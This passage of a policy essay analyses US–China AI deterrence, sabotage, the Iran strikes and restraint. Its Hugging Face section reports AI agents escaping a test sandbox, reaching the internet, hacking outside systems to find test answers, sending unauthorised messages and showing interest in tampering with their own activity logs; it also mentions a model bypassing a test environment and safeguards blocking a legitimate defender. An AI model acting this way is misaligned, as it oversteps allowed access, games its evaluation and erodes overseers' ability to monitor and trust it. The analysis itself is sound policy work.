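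The evidence from public models favours the sceptics so far, since Kimi K3 matched the best American ones in July 2026. But American companies have stronger unreleased models, and a recursion would probably begin with those. In any case, the argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. If China's leaders agree, they have little reason to risk a war over one American project.

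### Could a rival see the project in time?

China would also have to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeded. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could do this reliably. Foreign agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with R1, a model that needed far less computing power than its leading American competitors.

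Arnold adds that spies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and that a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. The spying could itself cause a confrontation, because an agent who monitors a rival's progress looks much like one who steals its secrets. A state could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. For example, China might buy large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

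Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a state watches 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. Its agencies recognise a real bid 90% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of harmless projects. On average they will flag 0.9 real bids and 1.9 harmless projects, so only about a third of their alarms will be correct.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would worry about hidden projects even without MAIM, which at least proposes inspections and regular talks. They also expect detecting a rival's project to be easier than Arnold does, because the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and in most projections a recursion takes months or years to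 produce superintelligence.

This answers the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but the problem remains unsolved. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the plan for inspections is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspectors, but a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it would need inspectors to detect. Until the rival agrees to inspections, a policy of attacking suspicious projects also makes every false alarm more dangerous.

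### Is the limit clear and the threat believable?

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. These include a believable and sufficiently severe threat, and a line that the rival must cross to take the unwanted action. The deterring state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. MIRI's essay argues that this leaves very little time to respond, and that developers will approach it gradually. A model that is better at ordinary programming will usually be better at AI research too, so an earlier line based on ability would also forbid many useful products. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training it. The essay favors a line based on something outsiders can measure, such as chip production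 or the amount of computing power in one place, although this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their limits through talks and, if the talks fail, through small attacks that serve as warnings.

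The cyberattack example only partly supports them. A state that shuts down another country's power grid does so deliberately, whereas a company whose AI systems do 80% of its research one month and 85% the next may not realise that it is approaching a foreign government's limit. The same American policy also makes sabotage riskier for China. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack, which Wildeford and Delaney cite as a reason why China might prefer to accept American superiority in AI.

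Small attacks may not be clear warnings either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require the target to know who attacked it, because the risk of losing the project discourages the target anyway. That may be true, but a company that suffers an unexplained failure doesn't learn which work it should stop. To send a warning, the attacker has to let the target know who was responsible and why, and then be ready for retaliation.

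The United States might not believe China's warnings. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. Escalating step by step would show that China was serious this time, but each step would also bring the two countries closer to war.

### Would sabotage delay a project for long enough?

A successful attack might achieve less than the attacker hoped. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre, move its training elsewhere, or spread the work over many sites. If someone interferes with a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. MIRI's essay describes tabletop exercises in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and the essay reports that neither cyberattacks nor even military strikes had so far stopped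 development altogether. These were a few games with invented rules, so they are weak evidence about a real conflict.

Hendrycks and Khoja think physical limits favour the attacker. Advanced AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, and powerful states could block its fragile supply chains for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but that would take money and time away from research.

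Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. If both losses are 100, C equals H in the terms used earlier, and the state never gains by yielding to the threat. It may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer to this: make a smaller demand. They would tie the threat to especially risky methods, above all a recursion, and let the rival continue with safer work. If the rival would lose 30 by giving up the risky methods, and an attack would still destroy a programme worth 100, the rival should yield as long as p − q is more than 0.3. This only works if the attacker can tell the two kinds of work apart and doesn't later demand more.

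How long a delay needs to be depends on whether the attacker fears domination by its rival or loss of control over AI. If China is six months behind, a six-month delay to the American programme lets China catch up and removes the immediate fear of domination. But if China keeps racing during the delay, both countries will approach a system that neither may be able to control. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. To reduce the danger of losing control, China would also have to limit its own development, and the US government would need a way to check that China had done so.

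### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

In a nuclear attack, the victim can see the missiles and usually tell who launched them, and enough of its own weapons would survive to destroy the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI sabotage lacks most of these features. The provocation is gradual, the AI project may be hidden, the attacker can hide its identity, and nobody knows how well the sabotage would work.

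Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test. MAD depends on retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM a state disables a threatening project before anyone has attacked. They add that MAD has prevented nuclear war though the world has never fully matched its assumptions. They also say MAIM has to last only some years, until states find something more stable.

The reply is right about how MAIM works, but it makes the comparison with the Cold War less reassuring. Under MAD, a government unsure about a warning could wait because it could still retaliate later, whereas under MAIM, waiting may mean losing the chance to act. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also saw an incentive to race in secret, since a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent an attack.

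Mazarr instead recommends making AI projects harder to destroy, by dispersing, concealing and defending them, and promising not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid such protection where a rival could see it as a drastic escalation, because a heavily protected race could cause panic.

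Whether a country should protect its data centres from attack depends mostly on how suddenly an AI advantage would arrive. If progress is gradual, protected data centres make an attack less tempting and pose little threat to other countries. But if recursive self-improvement could give one country dominance within months, a rival that saw its opponent moving data centres underground might attack before the work was finished.

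### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) assess the risk that states will go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. After working through three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

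This reverses the roles in Delaney's version of MAIM. The most dangerous period might come after the United States had built AGI, when it might be tempted to attack a Chinese project that was about to catch up. An agreement that only discouraged the follower from attacking the leader would not address this risk.

The odds also depend on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power, they may also convince them that a rival's project is worth attacking. MAIM depends on leaders believing AI is that powerful, because a government that expects little from superintelligence will not threaten anyone over it.

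*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that US officials rehearse deciding when and how they might try to prevent China from building AGI. It also warns that nobody may be able to observe the moment AGI arrives, and that having it would not automatically make a country dominant.

### What the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme delayed

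Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Over about 15 years, the United States and its partners tried sabotage, sanctions, a negotiated agreement and bombing, so the case offers some evidence about how each works.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium around 2009 and 2010. MIRI reports that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium, so the delay was fairly short.

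Sanctions helped to bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, which limited its uranium enrichment and let inspectors check the limits in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration estimated that the agreement extended the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year. After President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored US sanctions, Iran enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits.

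In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had declared that year, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Early US estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to about two years.

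The attacks did much less damage to Iran's enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms at up to 60% purity. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that 60% is a short technical step from the 90% needed for weapons, and that the stockpile could be enough for ten bombs. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the stockpile was intact, according to News.gr's *Το Ιράν αποθηκεύει ουράνιο υψηλού εμπλουτισμού σε υπόγεια εγκατάσταση* (2026). Iran had stored some of it in tunnels at Isfahan, where the bombing hit the entrance but seems to have left most of the complex undamaged.

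The bombing also made the programme harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, then agreed in September 2025 to let inspectors return to undamaged sites. It stopped implementing that agreement after the UN reimposed sanctions later that month, although it still allowed some inspections. JNS's *IAEA 'can't provide any information' on Tehran's enriched uranium* describes a later report in which the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped.

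A round of talks ended without progress on February 26, 2026, and two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That attack did not resolve the information problem either. In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany were again demanding that Iran let inspectors back in, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

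The attacks may have achieved their main aim, since Iran is not known to have built a nuclear weapon, though nobody can tell how far it would have got without them. The 2015 agreement also delayed the programme and let other governments monitor it reliably, but the bombing took away much of their ability to do so. That loss is a serious drawback for MAIM, because a state that has sabotaged a rival's project needs to know whether the rival has started again.

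### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not threaten to destroy the United States. The attacks on Iran therefore show what an attacker can achieve against a much weaker country, but they are very weak evidence of whether a government would dare to attack a nuclear-armed one.

Uranium is also easier to define and contain than AI. Inspectors can measure its purity, and Iran had a legal duty under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to let them do so. No comparable treaty covers AI. Bombing a data centre might destroy the chips, but the developer could keep copies of its models elsewhere, along with everything its researchers had learned. The attacks on Iran similarly destroyed equipment while much of the most valuable material survived, although uranium, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied.

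On the other hand, a delay may matter more in AI than in a nuclear programme. Iran's programme has lasted for decades, so a two-year delay is short by comparison. Moonshot was releasing a major model about every six months before the new US computing rule, so the same delay would span about four generations of its models. The largest training runs also need huge numbers of scarce chips, which might make them harder to restart than a centrifuge plant.

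### The first strikes on data centres

Iran's response to the 2026 attack showed that data centres can become military targets. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that this is believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict. Iran hit another Amazon site in Bahrain a month later (News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*, 2026).

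One of Delaney's objections to MAIM was that military strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects were far outside accepted behaviour. The Iranian strikes weaken that objection slightly, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building AI. An Iranian news agency said the aim in Bahrain was to find out how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not known whether the strikes affected that use.

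The strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to data centres outside the conflict area, which suggests that destroying a few buildings may not stop computing for long. Moving a very large training run would be harder, because it needs many advanced chips in one place.

RUSI, a British defence research institute, points out that an attacker can't easily tell who is using a commercial data centre, since cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work between sites. A state that meant only to interrupt a training run could therefore shut down hospitals, banks or military systems as well. The attacked government would have to decide how to respond before it knew which of these the attacker had meant to hit.

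## Restraint: holding back, agreeing limits and reassuring rivals

Restraint means choosing not to use an available option, and in a dispute over AI it can take three forms. A state that feels threatened can decline to coerce its rival. Both sides can accept limits before either deploys a system. And the side that is ahead can show that it won't use its lead to dominate the other.

A state may do nothing because it is showing restraint, because it can't act or because it doesn't care. Outsiders see the same inaction in each case, but the reason affects what the state will do next time. A state that was too weak may act once it is stronger, and one that saw no danger may react sharply once it sees one.

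### When states have accepted a rival's gain

Great powers often fight when one threatens to overtake another. Belfield cites the political scientist Graham Allison, who counted 16 challenges to a leading power and found that 12 ended in war. But Belfield also lists cases in which states accepted a large loss. The Soviet Union accepted its own dissolution between 1989 and 1991 without a major war. The British, French and Dutch empires broke up after the Second World War, in many places peacefully. The United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb, and again while it alone had the much more powerful thermonuclear bomb. American research on missile defence didn't lead to a conflict either, although Belfield notes that this could be because the defences didn't work.

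The imperial cases are weak evidence of restraint. France fought long wars in Indochina and Algeria before it left, and by 1991 the Soviet government had lost much of its control at home. The nuclear cases are closer to the AI problem, because the US government watched a rival acquire a dangerous technology and had the weapons to attack first. But it could also expect to deter the Soviet Union once both countries had the bomb. A state that expects a rival's AI to destroy its ability to retaliate could not rely on deterrence, so it would have more reason to attack than the United States had in the 1940s.

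### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best recent case for studying restraint. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using very difficult problems, isolated computers and reduced safeguards. The AI agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. No human had told them to attack anyone outside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the agents' activity to a research model the company never meant to release.

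Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, then wrote that there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*.

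This is a fairly clear example of restraint between companies. Hugging Face had suffered harm and could have used the publicity against OpenAI. Instead, the two companies investigated together, and OpenAI contributed to the 23-page report that Hugging Face published in late July. Cooperation also had practical advantages for Hugging Face, because only OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done, and it gave Hugging Face's security team access to models that it reserves for trusted defenders.

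Others pressed OpenAI harder. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives wanted it to disclose more. Business Standard reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for mandatory safety tests and disclosure of security incidents.

OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, and delayed some of its training runs. It had the security company CrowdStrike check its findings, while two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour independently. In its full report on August 26, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that OpenAI and the outside investigators also published their reports in Chinese. Translating a report takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but it let Chinese officials read the findings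 for themselves.

### How China reacted

Hugging Face analysed the attack with a Chinese model, Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. It had first tried leading American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests.

Much of the Chinese coverage focused on this. In Global Times' *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, a Chinese researcher said the incident exposed structural flaws in the closed American approach. The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day", which goes further than the evidence. A Hugging Face manager did say GLM-5.2 helped the company contain the attack quickly, but ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used it mostly to work out afterwards what had happened.

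The episode also supports a case for American restraint towards Chinese models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that a US ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had refused to help. The argument holds even if GLM-5.2 was useful only for the investigation. But a ban might have mattered less if Hugging Face had joined OpenAI's programme for trusted defenders before the attack instead of after it.

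Chinese officials said less at first. The Foreign Ministry's published transcript for July 22, the day after OpenAI's disclosure, doesn't mention the incident. Neither does *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2026* (2026), although reporters asked him about AI. Lin replied that China was ready to work with the United States on what the two presidents had agreed.

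The subject drew more official attention after OpenAI's full report. On August 29 *Science and Technology Daily*, which belongs to China's science ministry, covered the findings in strong but neutral language and proposed no policy. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called three days later for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack outside systems. That description closely matches the Hugging Face incident.

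### Was China showing restraint?

Nobody has reported that China threatened or punished OpenAI over the incident. Inaction would count as restraint only if Chinese leaders saw the incident as a danger to China, had some way to pressure OpenAI or the US government, and decided not to use it.

China probably had the means, as its rare-earth controls showed in 2025. Six days after OpenAI's disclosure, China threatened countermeasures over possible US sanctions on Chinese developers, as The Express Tribune's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reports.

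The July threat makes lack of means an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't help distinguish restraint from lack of concern. As a rough illustration, suppose an observer initially considers the three explanations equally likely. If China lacked the means, the chance of its threatening the United States over another AI dispute that week might be 10%. Under either of the other explanations, it might be 60%. After seeing the threat, the observer should put lack of means at about 8% and the other two explanations at about 46% each.

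The evidence about how concerned China is remains mixed. Before the incident, China already had rules on agents that behave improperly. In May, three government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from it. But the known victims in July were American, and most coverage treated the incident as an American failure or a Chinese success. ChinaTalk calls the real level of concern in China "murky" and says the government expects such threats to reach China eventually but doesn't yet see them as urgent.

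China also had little to gain from a threat. By July 28 OpenAI had already shut the research model away and begun tightening its controls, so demanding those steps would have achieved nothing. A Chinese deputy foreign minister had just been in Washington to follow up on the presidents' earlier understandings, and a quarrel could have disrupted those talks. A penalty might also have set a precedent for punishing foreign developers whose models escape, which other governments could have applied to Moonshot. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*.

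China may have had little concern and nothing useful to demand, which would explain its behaviour at least as well as restraint does. It may also have complained privately. An escaped American model that damaged Chinese networks would be a clearer test, because China would then have an obvious injury and a reason to ask for something in return.

### Agreeing on limits before deployment

Declining to coerce a rival leaves it free to deploy again. Belfield's preferred alternative is an agreement before deployment, with one clause on safety and another on use.

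The safety clause would forbid deployment until the developer had proved the system was aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Belfield expected most states to accept this in principle, since almost nobody wants an AI system that no one controls. The clause on use would specify what the system may do. Belfield thought people who work on AI safety had neglected this part. Even a perfectly aligned system could promote a narrow ideology or help its owner dominate other states.

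Some uses of AI would cause little dispute, such as medical research, clean energy and animated films. But research in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons as well as new sources of energy, and even technology for deflecting asteroids could have military uses. Using AI to prevent global catastrophes could also cause disputes, because it could involve surveillance or interference with other countries' armed forces.

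Belfield calls the negotiation a "Short Reflection". The name refers to the *Long Reflection*, a proposal by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord that humanity should take a long time to decide what it wants before making irreversible choices. Belfield argues that states can't leave all of this reflection until after deployment, because by then one state may already have imposed its own answer.

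The safety clause is hard to apply under Belfield's own definition of deployment, which includes starting a training run that will probably produce advanced AI. A developer can't prove that a system is aligned before the system exists, so the clause would have to work in stages. Before training, the developer might have to show that its methods are sound and that it can contain the result. It would then have to pass further tests before using or releasing the system. The stage between training and release matters because a rule that applied only to public releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's model caused harm during a test.

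Even with stages, no known test can prove that a highly capable model will behave as intended in every situation. A workable agreement would have to accept a lower standard, and the two governments may disagree about who should set it. In an August 30 essay, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel linked to China's state broadcaster, accused Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a matter of safety. It said that if an American company defined the rules, its competitors would always be judged "unsafe". But it also called for a scientific definition that both countries could accept, which is close to what the safety clause would need.

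The two countries already agree on some points. China's official AI safety framework has included the possibility of losing control of AI since 2024, and the government released a third version in September 2026. China's domestic system relies partly on outside testing but, unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

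The clause on use would be harder to agree. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026) describes a Chinese paper submitted to a UN body, which states that every country may choose its own path in developing AI. A list of permitted uses would restrict that choice. The US government has been no keener on limits, as Trump made clear at the September summit.

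### Could each side trust the other to comply?

An agreement also has to deter cheating, which requires better monitoring the more valuable advanced AI appears to be. Suppose a state would gain 100 by secretly breaking the agreement but lose 50 if inspectors caught it first. If they have a 70% chance of catching it, its expected loss is 35 and its expected gain is 30, so it complies. But if secretly building the system would gain it 1,000, its expected gain rises to 300 while its expected loss stays at 35. Inspectors would then need to catch more than 95% of violations to deter cheating.

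The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined it but ran a huge secret programme that Western governments failed to uncover for years. Defectors, including the scientist Ken Alibek, eventually revealed its scale. Belfield suggests that an AI agreement should protect such whistleblowers, and that inspectors could interview researchers and check their accounts for inconsistencies.

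Belfield describes two broad arrangements. States could build advanced AI together in one international project, as they did with the particle physics laboratory CERN. Each would then see everything from the inside, but they would have to share control of their most valuable technology. Belfield thinks it more likely that each state would keep its own project and let others monitor it. Inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and track where AI researchers work. States might also give notice of large training runs, or install locks that two governments must release before a run can start. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons set a precedent by allowing quite intrusive inspections.

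A rival could also inspect the training data to see, for instance, whether a developer had made its model play thousands of war games against itself. This would probably reveal more about a specialised system than a general one, because a model trained on ordinary books and websites will learn a lot of physics and military history whether or not its developer plans to use that knowledge for weapons.

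The Hugging Face incident also shows that even an honest developer may not know what its systems are doing. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but the company's security leaders didn't understand how significant this was until July. If a foreign inspector had asked in June whether the models were contained, OpenAI might have said yes in good faith. ChinaTalk reports that METR found at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with records of their own activity. Inspectors would therefore need records that the agents can't alter, as well as the company's cooperation.

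Independent testing could help. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites 19 unauthorised actions that Britain's AI Security Institute observed while testing agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models. The institute found these problems without relying on the developers to report them. But it could only test models it had access to, and a state that wanted to cheat would hide its most dangerous system.

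Belfield left open whether states could solve the commitment problem, and the events of 2026 support that caution. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September would provide information after something went wrong, but wouldn't let either side check the other's models beforehand.

### Showing that a lead will not be abused

Even without an agreement limiting how far ahead one country can get, the leader may want to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade other states that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They share the concern behind MAIM that a frightened rival might attack first, but they look for ways to make the lead less frightening, whereas MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to keep the leader from pulling ahead.

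The most extreme lead they consider is a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get one's way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, since a state would have to be nearly certain of surviving any retaliation. A rival might still fear that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it to end the rival's existence as an independent state. They call this outcome "trampling".

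Patell and Guest argue that it makes sense to ask the US government for reassurance even though private companies build the leading American systems, because the government can buy what the companies develop and foreign governments may not see much difference between the companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. The Yuyuan Tantian essay described Anthropic as a tool of the US government, even though the company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

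Reassuring rivals is difficult partly because of what Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. This is a version of Powell's argument that a rising state has little reason to keep its promises once it is stronger. A government's good behaviour under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it would behave without them.

They also describe a *type shift* problem, where intentions can change. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that the current US government would never trample it. If it expects two changes of government before the United States gains its advantage, and thinks each has a 20% chance of bringing aggressive leaders to power, its confidence falls to about 58%. The same leaders may also change their minds once dominance is within reach.

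### Why ordinary promises fail when the prize is very large

Suppose a government is building an advanced AI system and would lose 200 if its rival attacked before the system was finished. An aggressive government would gain 1,000 by using the finished system to dominate the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rival can't tell which kind it faces.

A public promise does little if a government would lose only 50 in reputation by breaking it. The aggressive government would make the promise, wait until the system was ready, and break it for a net gain of 950. The promise becomes reliable only if the loss in reputation is at least 1,000. Both kinds of government would then keep it, and the rival would be safe without learning which kind it faced.

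Spending money in advance works even less well. A restrained government would pay up to 200 to avoid the attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 1,200 because it would also gain the chance to dominate. An aggressive government will therefore match whatever a restrained one is willing to spend, so a rival can't tell from the spending which kind it faces. This reverses the earlier finding about threats, where spending in advance seemed to work better than public commitments because a government that doesn't care about an issue won't pay to look determined.

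An aggressive government would reveal itself only in unusual circumstances. In the model, the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 1,200, and the government would have to prefer an immediate war to an advantage it couldn't use. It might prefer war if it expected the rival to catch up soon and become dangerous.

Ordinary penalties are unlikely to be that large. Other states usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, which matters much less to a country that no longer needs their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since the United States might prefer being an admired and prosperous country to being a tyrannical one. But they think this probably wouldn't be enough to reassure a frightened rival.

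### Making abuse impossible in advance

A *foreclosure guarantee* avoids the question of motives by making trampling impossible, or at least extremely difficult. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even when the government asks.

Patell and Guest identify four difficulties. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and users often get around the refusals. Rivals would need to verify both that the known systems were safe and that the United States had no secret ones, which could require monitoring much of its computing. A system that never designs a weapon could still help invent something that people turn into a weapon. Finally, an obedient system might help build a successor without the same limits.

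The last difficulty shows how a guarantee against domination can conflict with safety. Each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same restriction. But developers may need to correct a system's goals if it starts to behave dangerously, and this arrangement would be designed to make some goals very hard to change, even if the developers had chosen the wrong ones.

### What the United States could do now

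Weaker measures need no new technology. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The US government could follow the same principle in its own use of AI, keep a record of any system from which it had removed the restriction, and limit who could use it. It could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Regular talks would let a rival see whether American intentions were changing, although officials could easily say things in them that they didn't mean.

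Congress could make it harder for a president to launch a sudden attack. Presidents have often used limited force without its approval, including in the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A new law could require the president to consult Congress first, but its wording could exclude AI-enabled attacks, which could be over in hours and might involve no soldiers. One earlier bill, for example, defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week. Patell and Guest also recommend closing exceptions that let presidents avoid telling most of Congress about some covert operations and secret weapons programmes.

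Together, these measures might slow an attack and give opponents at home a chance to object, but none would stop a determined president, and a later government could reverse most of them. They would also restrain the president in cases unrelated to AI, so Congress may have other reasons to adopt or reject them.

### More speculative measures

Patell and Guest consider three stronger measures, which they accept are far from current policy. The United States could place something valuable in *escrow*, meaning that a third party holds it and the United States loses it if it breaks its promise. Advanced chips might work, because American companies could use them remotely while they sat in a country able to seize or destroy them. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from dominating rivals, and a country powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips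 back.

An *active shield* is a weapon that can't be used to attack first. It might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, but then its owner would have reason to fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real one to keep it locked. A weapon that disables itself inside another country's borders would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location. Even so, rivals would need proof that the United States had no large stock of ordinary weapons.

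Under *automatic degradation*, a first strike by the United States would trigger the loss of some of its own assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a milder version. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. They returned in September 2025. Diplomats had weeks to argue about that decision, whereas a machine could shut down American defences after a false alarm and cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

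### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

Patell and Guest point out that a rival will rarely be certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it to dominate others. All these measures look inadequate if the rival is certain, but it may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

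Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 units if the United States trampled it and 300 by starting a war to prevent this. If the rival is certain that the United States will become dominant, it will attack unless it thinks the chance of being trampled is below 30%. Suppose instead that it sees an 80% chance that dominance is possible and, if so, an 80% chance that the United States will achieve it. The combined chance is 64%, so the rival will hold back as long as it thinks the chance that a dominant United States would trample it is below about 47%. If modest reforms lower that estimate from 60% to 40%, they prevent the war, even though the rival still sees considerable danger.

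Some measures meant to reassure a rival could alarm it instead. If the Pentagon announced rules for weapons invented by AI, a rival might conclude that the United States was close to having them. Suppose the announcement lowers the rival's estimate that the United States would misuse such weapons if it had them from 60% to 50%, but raises its estimate that the United States will have them from 50% to 70%. The rival's estimate of the overall chance of misuse then rises from 30% to 35%. General measures, such as stronger congressional control over war, reveal less about what the government is building.

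### Is restraint a concession?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, which would suffer greatly in a war with another major power even if it won. This is their reply to the objection that the United States shouldn't give up anything to reassure its adversaries. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The argument holds as long as Americans value a lower risk of war more than the ability to destroy another state's independence.

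The reply is a good answer to the claim that reassurance is a favour to the enemy, but it doesn't show how much the United States should give up to reassure a rival. Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war over AI unlikely. If such a war would do 10,000 units of harm and a measure lowers its probability from 3% to 2%, the measure prevents 100 units of expected harm. That could easily justify regular talks or a change to a model specification, but probably not handing a large share of the country's chips to a foreign government.

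Patell and Guest also acknowledge that a country able to bind itself may face pressure to make other binding commitments. If the United States guaranteed a rival's sovereignty, the rival might next demand a promise not to use AI to defend Taiwan. If the United States refused, the rival might treat the refusal as proof of hostile intentions. A commitment limited to the survival of other states would be easier to justify at home, but it would leave unresolved many of the disputes that could lead to war.

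## How AI companies press and restrain one another

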